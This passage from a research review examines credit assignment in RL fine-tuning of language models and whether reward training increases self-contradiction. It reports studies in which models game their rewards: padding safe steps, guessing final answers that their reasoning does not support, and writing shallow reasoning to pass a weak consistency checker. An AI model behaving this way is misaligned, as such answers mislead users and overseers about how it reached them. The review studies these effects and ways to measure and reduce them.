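A small example, not taken from the papers, shows how Shapley values assign credit when an answer contradicts itself. Suppose sentence A says the Orley Valley line has nine stations and sentence B says it has eleven. The grader gives an answer 1 point if it contains only one of these sentences, and 0.5 if it contains both, because they contradict each other.

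| Order of adding the sentences | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | −0.5 |
| B, then A | −0.5 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each sentence gets 0.25, the same as if the software had split the score in half. Neither gets a penalty, although the answer would have scored higher without one of them.

Scoring from left to right uses only the first row. Each sentence receives the change in score when the policy wrote it, so A gets 1 and B gets −0.5. The total is still 0.5, but only this method penalizes the later sentence, and it does so even if A was the false one.

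The difference affects what the policy learns. PPO judges a token only by the rewards that come after it. Suppose the policy has written A and can now either stop or write B. The table shows the reward still to come in each case:

| Method | If it writes B | If it stops |
|---|---|---|
| One final score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values, α = 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shapley values, α = 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Left to right | −0.5 | 0 |

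With Shapley values, training favours writing B, even though B halves the total score. The penalty for the contradiction falls on A, whose reward drops from 1 to 0.25 because the software calculates it after the answer is complete. In this example, training stops favouring B only when α is below two-thirds, and Cao and colleagues used higher values. Real answers have many more parts, and nobody has tested whether the effect occurs in practice.

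Left-to-right scoring avoids the problem, but it needs a grader that can score unfinished answers. Zhang points out that reward models are trained on complete answers, so their scores for partial ones are often inaccurate. For example, an answer's score could rise by several points at the sentence that addresses the question, even if the earlier sentences were necessary preparation.

SCAR only partly avoids this difficulty, because an answer with blanks is also unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model can score such texts sensibly. Changes in the PPO critic's predictions are also, in effect, left-to-right scores, but they penalise B only if the critic detects the clash.

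### Sentences first, then tokens

Scores for individual tokens may be too fine. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that people judge answers by claims and sentences, so dividing one noisy score among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. Their method first divides the credit among sentences. To estimate how much each sentence matters, software deletes one word from it, in up to three different ways, and records how the reward model's score changes. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, which gives every token a weight w_t. The advantage of a token is

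A_t = A × [ (1 − λ) + λ × clip(w_t / average weight) ]

where A is the advantage of the whole answer, λ sets how much the weights matter, and clip keeps the ratio within fixed limits. This λ has nothing to do with the one in GAE.

The weights are never negative, so every token's advantage has the same sign as the whole answer's. If the Orley Valley answer did better than expected, training would still reinforce "eleven", though more or less strongly than the other words. The same is true of many other methods. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) gives their general form as a single advantage multiplied by non-negative weights that add up to one.

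Lafuente-Mercado also warns about LoRA, a common way to save memory by training only a small addition to a model. With LoRA, token weights based on the model's output probabilities can become almost uniform or concentrate on a few irrelevant tokens. An experiment might then show no benefit from token-level credit only because the weights carried no useful information.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on conversations and had GPT-4o-mini compare the resulting answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred the S2T-RLHF answer in 53.0 percent of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and the ordinary RLHF answer in 36.5 percent, with the rest tied. S2T-RLHF had a smaller lead over SCAR, at 48.1 to 43.1 percent. When a larger reward model judged answers to adversarial prompts from another collection, SCAR beat S2T-RLHF by 49.6 to 44.4 percent. A training step took about 21 seconds with S2T-RLHF, 27 with SCAR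 and 12 with ordinary RLHF.

Chen and colleagues mainly aimed for stability, which they measured by how much the training objective changed from one step to the next. In the first 1,000 steps, the average change was 0.0010 with S2T-RLHF and 0.0113 with ordinary RLHF. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, it was 0.0072 with S2T-RLHF and 0.0111 with ordinary RLHF. They describe a tenfold reduction in both periods, but the reduction in the later period was only about a third. In a run with a high learning rate, the rewards of SCAR and attention-based credit fell below zero, while those of S2T-RLHF did not. This fits their argument about noise, but it is a single run.

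### Sending each reward to the tokens it depends on

Some tasks come with several checkable rewards. A model that turns questions into database queries, for example, can earn one reward for the right format, one for a query that runs and one for a query that returns the right result. An earlier method, GDPO, calculates an advantage for each reward and adds them up, but gives every token the same total. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, propose a method called MRTPO that distributes each reward separately:

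1. Each response gets a separate advantage A_k for each reward k, calculated within its group as in GRPO.
2. Software writes out the information that each checker uses, such as the required format, the database's error message or a correct query.
3. The policy reads its own finished response again in two contexts. One prompt contains the information for all the rewards, and the other leaves out the information for reward k. This requires no new writing.
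4. At each token t, software compares the policy's next-token probabilities in the two contexts. The distance between them, q, is 0 if the probabilities are identical and at most 1. A large distance means that the token depends on what the checker looks for.
5. Each token gets a weight for each reward, where q̄_k is the average distance over the response:

w_{k,t} = (1 − β) + β × q_{k,t} / q̄_k

6. The token's advantage is the sum of A_k × w_{k,t} over all the rewards. Software then rescales the advantages and limits how much credit can move.

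With β = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, a token that is irrelevant to a reward gets a weight of 0.5, and one with three times the average relevance gets a weight of 2. The weights average 1, so a response keeps the same total credit for each reward. One response contained a query that referred to a nonexistent table called "telefone". The penalties fell mainly on that name and on the columns the query selected, while the credit for correct formatting went to the formatting tags.

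MRTPO can penalise one word in a good answer because each reward has its own sign. Suppose the Orley Valley answer had an advantage of +1 for usefulness and −0.8 for consistency. GDPO would give every token +0.2. If "eleven" had average relevance to usefulness and five times the average relevance to consistency, MRTPO would give it weights of 1 and 3, and an advantage of 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. A word with average relevance to usefulness and none to consistency would get 1 − 0.4 = +0.6. These hypothetical figures leave out the rescaling in the last step. Zhai and colleagues did not use a reward for consistency, which would require a checker that can reliably find contradictions.

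Their main results are average accuracies, in percent:

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.37 | 67.32 | 68.60 |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.93 | 71.55 | 73.15 |
| Instructions with several constraints, Qwen3-4B | 61.12 | 61.37 | 62.54 |
| Instructions with several constraints, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.54 | 56.67 | 57.36 |

The gains are small, but they probably come from which parts of a response receive credit. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights within each response, the 7B model's accuracy on database queries fell to 71.03 percent, slightly below GDPO's. The gain in training speed was larger. On a third task, which required calling software tools, 97 percent of responses had the required format after ten training steps, compared with 2 percent for GDPO.

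The method is far from exact. Some checkers read a known part of the response, such as a required closing phrase. That part made up about a tenth of the tokens on average and received about 30 percent of the relevance, so most of the relevance still went to the rest of the response.

MRTPO also shortened responses. The 3B model's responses to the database questions were 40 percent shorter with MRTPO than with GDPO, although none of the rewards were based on length. Zhai and colleagues suggest this happened because reasoning that had no effect on the query received less credit. They did not test this explanation separately, but the result shows that changing where credit is assigned can change how much a model writes.

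### Penalising everything from the first mistake on

Cliff, the method that Han and colleagues propose, divides a wrong answer at only one point. A second language model, the teacher, first solves the problem itself. If a program confirms its solution, the teacher reads each of the policy's answers and identifies the first sentence with a genuine mistake. Tokens then get the following advantages:

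- in a right answer: A_right − b
- in a wrong answer, before the first mistake: λ × A_right − b
- in a wrong answer, from the first mistake on: A_wrong − b

A_right and A_wrong are the usual GRPO advantages, and b is an offset that makes the average over all tokens zero. λ sets how much credit the part of a wrong answer before the error gets, and Han and colleagues chose 0. Suppose a group has two right and two wrong answers of 100 tokens each, and both wrong answers go wrong halfway through. GRPO would give +1 to every token in the right answers and −1 to every token in the wrong ones. Cliff gives +0.75 to tokens in the right answers, −0.25 to those in the first halves of the wrong ones and −1.25 to those in their second halves.

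A true sentence after the first mistake gets the same penalty as a false one. Han and colleagues justify this by arguing that later reasoning depends on an invalid start. That is often true of a mathematical proof but much less so of a biography. In the experiment with falsified birthdays, an early error barely affected the later facts.

Cliff raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B on mathematics from 61.68 percent with GRPO to 65.66 percent. When the teacher judged only whole answers, accuracy was 62.37 percent, so most of the gain came from locating the mistake. On programming problems, Phi-4-mini did no better with Cliff (24.93 percent) than when the teacher judged only whole answers (24.94 percent). The teachers were reasonably good at finding the first mistake. Given a correct solution, they placed it an average of 1.2 to 3.8 sentences away from where human experts did.

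Han and colleagues also tracked where the first mistake occurred. In Phi-4-mini's wrong answers, it moved to about the middle of the answer over the first 50 or so training steps and then stayed there. This is the closest any of the four experiments came to measuring accuracy late in an answer. It shows that wrong answers stayed correct for longer, but it doesn't cover anything after the first mistake. None of the experiments counted contradictions.

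One of the sample answers in Han's paper contradicts itself. Asked to count the three-digit numbers that have an odd number of even digits, the model got 450, then got 400 when it checked this by a second method, and gave 450 as the final result without mentioning the disagreement. 450 is correct, but the model reached it only because several counting errors cancelled out. A program that checks only the final result would give this answer full marks, and training would reinforce the contradiction. The teacher rejected the answer at the first counting error, so Cliff would penalise everything from there on, including the contradiction.

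### More rewards to exploit

One objection to all of these methods is that a policy with more rewards to earn has more ways to exploit them. If a grader gave 0.1 points for every sentence that looked good on its own, a policy could raise its total simply by writing more sentences. Something similar happened with Cliff when Han and colleagues set λ to 1, which gave the sound beginning of a wrong answer as much credit as a right answer. The average response grew from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens, and accuracy fell from 65.66 to 63.98 percent. They suspect that the policy was drawing out the safe early steps before attempting the difficult ones. Even the better setting produced longer responses than GRPO, which averaged 1,279 tokens.

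SCAR and MRTPO address this objection by only redistributing credit. With SCAR, the rewards for the parts always add up to the score of the whole answer, so an extra sentence raises the total only if it raises that score. Cao and colleagues use this to prove that the policy with the highest expected reward is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

However, the proof only compares totals for complete answers. As the two-sentence example shows, PPO can still favour a sentence that lowers the total, because it does not account for that sentence's effect on earlier rewards. Left-to-right scoring is safer here because each reward depends only on the text so far.

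Redistributing a score also does not correct the grader's faults. If a length bias adds 0.02 points for a sentence of padding, SCAR assigns them to that sentence, and the policy may learn more quickly to pad. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a faulty reward model, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient training also makes badly specified rewards easier to optimise. Cao and colleagues don't report how long the answers became, so their results don't show whether SCAR's higher scores came partly from longer answers.

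## Training runs that measure contradiction before and after

To test directly whether reward training makes a model contradict itself more, researchers have to count contradictions on the same prompts before and after training. None of the experiments that rewarded parts of an answer separately did this. Wang and colleagues did it for final answers, in the image-question test whose repetition and contradiction results were reported at the start. Other groups have instead tracked mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer, which rose much more.

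### Image questions that provoke failures

PatternEval, a test by Wang and colleagues, has 2,415 prompts, each combining an image with a question. They built it by finding recurring faults in models' answers and gathering more questions of the kinds that produced them. Failure rates are therefore higher than in ordinary use, but comparing them before and after training is still informative because the prompts stay the same.

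A language model, Seed-2.0-Pro, reads each delivered answer with its question and image and checks for four faults:

- leaked reasoning, such as "wait, let me look again"
- needless repetition
- contradiction
- performative reasoning, which looks like analysis but does nothing to support the conclusion

In one example of a contradiction from the judge's instructions, an answer derives x = 3, confirms it by substitution and then gives x = 5 as the result. A wrong answer does not count as a fault in itself.

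On the 2,500 answers that Wang and colleagues used to compare graders with people, this judge found about three-quarters of the contradictions, but only 53.7 percent of the contradictions it reported matched the human labels. Such errors add noise to a before-and-after comparison, but they would not hide a large increase in contradictions unless the error rates changed during training.

Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL with GRPO on 44,200 problems in mathematics, logic and document reading. One run rewarded only a correct final answer, and another also penalised the four faults. The models answered without a separate reasoning stage. The results on PatternEval, in percent, were as follows:

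| Model | Correct answers | Leaked reasoning | Repetition | Contradiction | Performative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 45.71 | 25.80 | 33.00 | 12.96 | 20.12 |
| 4B, reward for correctness | 48.05 | 33.83 | 43.77 | 13.83 | 20.99 |
| 4B, with penalties | 47.30 | 24.51 | 18.84 | 11.01 | 15.61 |
| 8B, before training | 49.37 | 23.44 | 25.34 | 9.65 | 15.90 |
| 8B, reward for correctness | 50.57 | 31.50 | 36.27 | 9.91 | 17.25 |
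| 8B, with penalties | 50.71 | 17.23 | 15.24 | 10.85 | 12.05 |

Rewarding correctness alone raised repetition by almost 11 points in both models. On 2,415 prompts, contradictions appeared in about 21 more answers from the smaller model and six more from the larger one. Chance could produce a difference of up to about two points with that many prompts, so neither increase is distinguishable from no change. The results are evidence against a large rise in contradiction, but a rise of two points could have gone undetected. Each result comes from a single training run, so the results don't show how much runs vary.

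Repetition may have increased without more contradiction because repeating a claim makes an answer longer without adding anything new that could clash. Contradiction may also have increased without being recorded, because the judge checks for leaked reasoning first and, if two statements clash inside a leaked passage, counts only the leak. Leaked reasoning rose by about eight points in both models, so some new contradictions could have been counted as leaks, but the published rates don't show how many.

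### A small penalty for contradictions

Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the penalties lowered the contradiction rate by 2.8 points in the 4B model, which is more than chance would easily explain. In the 8B model, the rate was 0.9 points higher, which is within the range of chance. Repetition fell by more than 20 points in both models.

The reward design may explain part of this difference. A correct answer earned 1 point, minus 0.05 for leaked reasoning, 0.05 for repetition, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.02 for performative reasoning, with the total deduction capped at 0.1. A second model, PatternRM, checked a random 60 percent of the answers for these faults. Wrong answers earned 0 whatever their faults, so training never penalised contradictions in them.

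How much a deduction of 0.02 matters depends on the other answers in the group. Take eight answers to one question, one of them correct but contradictory, and apply the usual GRPO formula:

| Other answers in the group | Advantage of the contradictory answer | Advantage of the other correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct, four wrong | +0.97 | +1.01 |
| Seven correct | −2.65 | +0.38 |

In the mixed group, training reinforces the contradictory answer almost as strongly as the consistent ones. When every answer in a group is correct, the same small deduction becomes a strong penalty. The method therefore discourages contradiction mainly on questions that the model already answers reliably. These figures are illustrative and don't come from the study. The study is a weak test of what a larger penalty could achieve.

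The penalties also lowered average accuracy across ten other tests of reasoning and document reading. The 4B model averaged 75.83 percent before training, 77.89 percent after training with a reward for correctness, and 76.02 percent when the penalties were added. The 8B model's average fell much less, from 79.59 percent without the penalties to 78.89 percent with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a smaller model relies more on wordy, self-correcting attempts to reach the right answer.

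### Longer answers have more faults of some kind

Wang and colleagues also ran PatternEval on 25 existing models, each with and without a reasoning stage. They averaged the length and fault rate of each model's correct and wrong answers separately. Longer answers had more faults, with a correlation of 0.64 without reasoning and 0.84 with it. When the researchers sorted individual answers by length, the longest sixth had the most faults. Without reasoning, about 86 percent of the wrong answers in that group and 56 percent of the correct ones had at least one fault.

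This correlation doesn't show that length causes the faults. A hard question can lead to both a long answer and a confused one, and repetition makes an answer longer by definition. The correlation is also weak evidence about contradiction, which was the rarest of the four faults. Averaged over all models and both modes, contradiction appeared in 2.74 percent of answers, compared with 12.75 percent for leaked reasoning and 8.49 percent for repetition.

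Contradiction varied far more between models than it did during training:

| Model | Contradiction without reasoning | Contradiction with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.62% | 3.11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91% | 0.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% |

Models trained on rewards can therefore produce very few contradictions, even on prompts that provoke them, but comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of reward training.

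### Reasoning that supports another answer

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, measured how often a model's reasoning and final answer disagree as training on final answers proceeds. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on image problems and tested it on 2,500 questions from five collections, mostly mathematics and general knowledge. In one response, the reasoning reached X = −11, but the boxed final answer was 10.

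A language model identified the conclusion that the reasoning supported and compared it with the final answer, ignoring differences in format such as a missing unit. The two differed in about 5 percent of responses before training, 6 percent at step 60, and 19 percent at step 140. Most of these mismatched responses were wrong, but those that were correct also increased, from about 2 to 6 percent of all responses.

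Accuracy alone would have hidden this change. The table shows the final results, in percent, for ordinary training and for three methods that also reward the reasoning:

| Training | Correct | Correct but mismatched | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Reward for the final answer | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| Also a score for each step | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Also a separate score for each response | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
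| Also a ranking of correct responses | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

By the end of ordinary training, the whole gain in accuracy consisted of correct answers that the model's reasoning didn't support. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent peaked at about 51 percent between steps 20 and 30, then fell as training continued.

The judge makes some errors that could inflate the mismatch rate. Some questions show their answer choices only in the image, which the judge isn't given, so it may not recognise that the letter in the box matches the object in the reasoning. It can also miss a brief correction and treat the withdrawn answer as the model's conclusion. But the first error can't explain the rise from 1.76 to 14.71 percent on questions without answer choices. On multiple-choice questions, the rate rose from 5.88 to 20.40 percent.

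Guessing explains some of the mismatches. If a model's calculation gives a number that isn't among the choices, the model can still earn the reward by picking the nearest one, as Jia and colleagues observed on multiple-choice questions. On open questions, the model more often derived one result and then gave a different number as its final answer without deriving it. When such a guess is correct, GRPO also reinforces the reasoning that led to a different answer.

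In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four Qwen models they trained on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles. GPT-5 judged about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training. Mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer persisted throughout and often became more common. When the two disagreed, the final answer was correct more often than the reasoning, as one would expect if training had rewarded only the final answer.

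These rates should be interpreted cautiously because they also count responses whose reasoning contains no identifiable answer. After ordinary training, the smallest model had a rate of 100 percent on one set of puzzles, but this is weak evidence of contradiction because a model that answers without any real reasoning has not contradicted itself.

### The effect of the training problems

Training on final answers doesn't always increase mismatches. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems without images, and tested it on the same 2,500 image questions. The mismatch rate fell from 5.04 to 3.44 percent, and accuracy rose from 49.12 to 51.96 percent. The comparison run, trained on image problems, ended with a mismatch rate of 8.24 percent. That is well below the 19 percent in their main experiment, so the size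 of the increase is uncertain even for one model and one source of training problems.

A likely reason for the difference is that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in arithmetic. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the reasoning and the answer rarely differed in correctness on text-only mathematics problems, and attributes this to the large number of possible answers. If a wrong calculation almost never earns a reward, training has few mismatched responses to reinforce. In samples of 500 responses produced during training, Jia and colleagues found mismatches in at most 0.4 percent of those to GSM8K problems but in 6.2 to 10.8 percent of those to image problems, which fits this explanation.

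The number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation, since mismatches also rose on open image questions. A model can misread a diagram, reason correctly from the mistake and then give an answer that fits the picture better. In text-only arithmetic, it has no second source of information. Jia and colleagues don't treat their comparison as a test of images alone, because the two collections also differ in difficulty and subject.

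### Examination questions in law and medicine

The problem can also appear without images. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on written exam questions in Chinese law and American medicine. A law question could have several correct options, and the model earned the reward only if it selected all of them and no others. During ordinary training on the law questions, the share of responses whose reasoning conflicted with the final choice rose from 7 to 31 percent.

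The researchers sorted the mismatches into three types. In the first, the reasoning rejected every option. In the second, it endorsed more options than the final answer included. In the third, it endorsed one option while the answer gave another. The second and third types accounted for most of the increase. The model seems to have learned which options to select without learning to explain why the others were wrong. Mismatches appeared in 41.6 percent of responses with a wrong final answer and 23.1 percent of those with a right one.

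Unlike Jia and colleagues' model, this one improved even by the stricter standard. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose from 28.5 to 45.0 percent in law and from 42.5 to 57.8 percent in medicine. Ordinary training made the model much better at choosing answers, but its explanations did not improve as much.

To correct this, Lin and colleagues used another 7B model as a checker. The checker reads only the question and the reasoning, and lists the options that the reasoning endorses. If the list differs from the final answer, or if the reasoning contains no clear judgment, the response loses a point. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the rewards are:

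| | Reasoning matches the answer | Reasoning doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |

A correct answer that conflicts with the reasoning therefore earns no more reward than a wrong answer that matches it. The checker needs no legal or medical knowledge, because it only has to identify which options a text accepts or rejects.

Lin and colleagues also made some of the training questions harder to guess. They split easy questions into separate statements and recombined statements from different questions. The options of an ordinary question are often related, so one recognisable option can give away the rest. The table shows the effect of each change, with all figures in percent:

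| Training | Law, correct | Law, consistent | Medicine, correct | Medicine, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 92.3 | 49.4 | 88.7 |
| Reward for the final answer | 58.5 | 69.3 | 63.6 | 81.3 |
| Recombined questions | 56.9 | 75.3 | 65.3 | 89.0 |
| Consistency reward | 56.3 | 93.8 | 62.3 | 89.3 |
| Both changes | 56.4 | 94.1 | 66.2 | 89.5 |

In law, the consistency reward accounted for most of the improvement. In medicine, recombining the questions restored consistency almost as well as rewarding it directly. This supports the view that mismatches increase when a model can earn rewards by guessing.

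The measurements rely on judgments by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which had a correlation of 0.61 with those of one human annotator on samples of 100 responses from each field. This correlation is high enough to make a rise from 7 to 31 percent convincing, but too low to interpret small differences. Experts in law and medicine also rated 50 responses for logical soundness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.3 after ordinary training and 3.5 with both changes, a much smaller gain than one might expect from the consistency rates.

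### How a model can exploit a consistency reward

A policy can satisfy a consistency checker by reasoning better or by writing less that the checker could flag. Lin and colleagues saw the latter when they skipped a short first stage of training that rewarded the model for discussing the options one at a time. The reasoning became much shorter and more superficial, even on questions that needed careful analysis. Replacing the checker with text patterns lowered accuracy by 11.4 percent, and the model wrote short responses that fitted the patterns.

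The checker also has to detect mismatches reliably. Measured against DeepSeek-V3, the 7B checker found 94 percent of the mismatches, while the 1.5B checker found 40 percent and the 0.5B checker found 21 percent. When Lin and colleagues trained with the 1.5B checker, the policy learned to write simple reasoning that the checker could follow. A higher consistency rate therefore isn't enough to show that the reasoning has improved, and researchers also need to look at accuracy and how much the model still explains.

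Jia and colleagues avoid rewarding wrong answers for being consistent. Their judge compares only the correct responses to a question and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning. A response's score is its number of wins plus half its number of ties, divided by the number of comparisons. Its extra reward is that score minus the average score. If one of four correct responses ranks first, two tie for second and one ranks last, their extra rewards are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, and wrong responses still get 0.

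The published rates imply that wrong responses whose answers didn't match their reasoning fell from about 13 percent of all responses under ordinary training to about 2 percent under this design, even though it never directly penalises those mismatches. The policy seems to have learned a general habit of answering in line with its reasoning.

*CORA* replaces the large judge with a small text classifier, which Cao and colleagues trained on about 90,000 labelled responses. As in GDPO, training adds separate advantages for correctness and consistency so that neither reward overwhelms the other. Mismatches were less common than after ordinary training in 17 of 20 combinations of model and test. The best results came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose mismatch rate on one set of puzzles fell from 16.29 to 3.37 percent. In the other three combinations, all with the smaller models, the rate rose by 2.5 to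 7.8 percentage points.

For some tasks, software can check for contradictions without a language model as the judge. In *See, Measure, and Reason* (2026), a model examines images of tissue, reports counts of what it sees and then answers a question about them. Software works out which answer the reported counts imply and compares it with the answer the model gave. Fixed rules like these are hard to exploit, but they require the relevant claims to appear in a known format. They could detect the contradiction between nine and eleven stations on the Orley Valley line only if the model had entered both numbers in labelled fields.

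*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes a reward for consistency between separate answers, not within one text. The reward is for models that judge whether a case complies with a set of rules. It compares the verdict on the full set with verdicts on single rules from separate requests. The researchers had first trained models to imitate consistent examples, but those models generalised poorly to new cases.

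### Why one measure rose and the other barely moved

The small change in PatternEval and the large increases in mismatch don't necessarily conflict. Most of the mismatch studies compare a reasoning section with a final answer, while PatternEval measures contradictions anywhere in the delivered text. If a product hides the reasoning, readers can't see the mismatch. For example, the hidden reasoning could favour option B while the delivered paragraph consistently favours option C.

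The two measures overlap because PatternEval's definition of contradiction includes a derivation that conflicts with the final answer, and its models often show their working in the delivered text. But if a model derives 12, writes "wait, let me check" and boxes 15 without explaining the change, Jia's judge could report a mismatch, whereas PatternEval's judge would probably count the passage as leaked reasoning. The eight-point rise in leaked reasoning may therefore include some responses that would be counted as mismatches in the other studies. Running both judges on the same responses would show how many.

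The experiments also differ in other ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-VL, 4B and 8B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
| Test questions | Images, chosen to provoke faults | Images, five standard collections | Written law and medicine exams |
| What the judge compares | Any two claims in the delivered text | Reasoning and final answer | Reasoning and final answer |
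| Rate before training | 12.96% and 9.65% | 5.04% | 7% (law) |
| Rate after training | 13.83% and 9.91% | 19% | 31% (law) |

The starting rates matter because PatternEval concentrates on questions that models already answer badly. If training mainly spread contradictions to questions that models used to answer well, this test would miss much of the change. But multiple-choice exams make guessing unusually easy, so they may exaggerate what happens in other uses.

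The evidence that training increases mismatches between the reasoning and the answer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increases contradictions in the delivered text. It also points to a reward that depends only on the final answer as the cause. Such a reward can cause mismatches in short responses too, and none of these studies shows that mismatches become more likely towards the end of a long one.

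### The missing count for RLHF

No one appears to have published a count of contradictions within long answers before and after RLHF. Nearly all the studies above use small Qwen models and questions with checkable answers. All of them use images except the work on law and medicine, which uses multiple-choice questions. These studies' results may not apply to a chat assistant that writes a thousand words on a subject with no single correct answer.

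Preference reward models score the whole answer, but they can give longer answers higher scores and fail to penalise contradictions. Results from training on tasks with checkable answers therefore don't show whether RLHF increases or reduces self-contradiction.

The closest case is *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which describes reinforcement learning for texts of thousands of words. One reward model learned from human preferences between pieces of writing, another scores whether a text's length suits the task, and a further reward covers format. Training puts the rewards on a common scale before combining them, so that length can't outweigh quality. ConStory-Bench includes the resulting model but not its starting model, so it provides no before-and-after count of contradictions.

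Length alone no longer makes it impractical to count contradictions. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* reports a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge of stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The researchers inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements, some with the two statements about 101,000 words apart. The judge detected and correctly categorized all but one pair, and distance made no measurable difference. An earlier, weaker judge had found 93 percent of contradictions in the shorter stories and 53 percent in the longer ones.

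The researchers also inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements, and the judge falsely reported a contradiction of the targeted type in a quarter of them. The planted contradictions were explicit and easy to notice, so the test doesn't show how many natural ones the judge would find. A before-and-after count would need people to check a sample from each model, especially if training had changed the writing style and with it the judge's rate of false reports.
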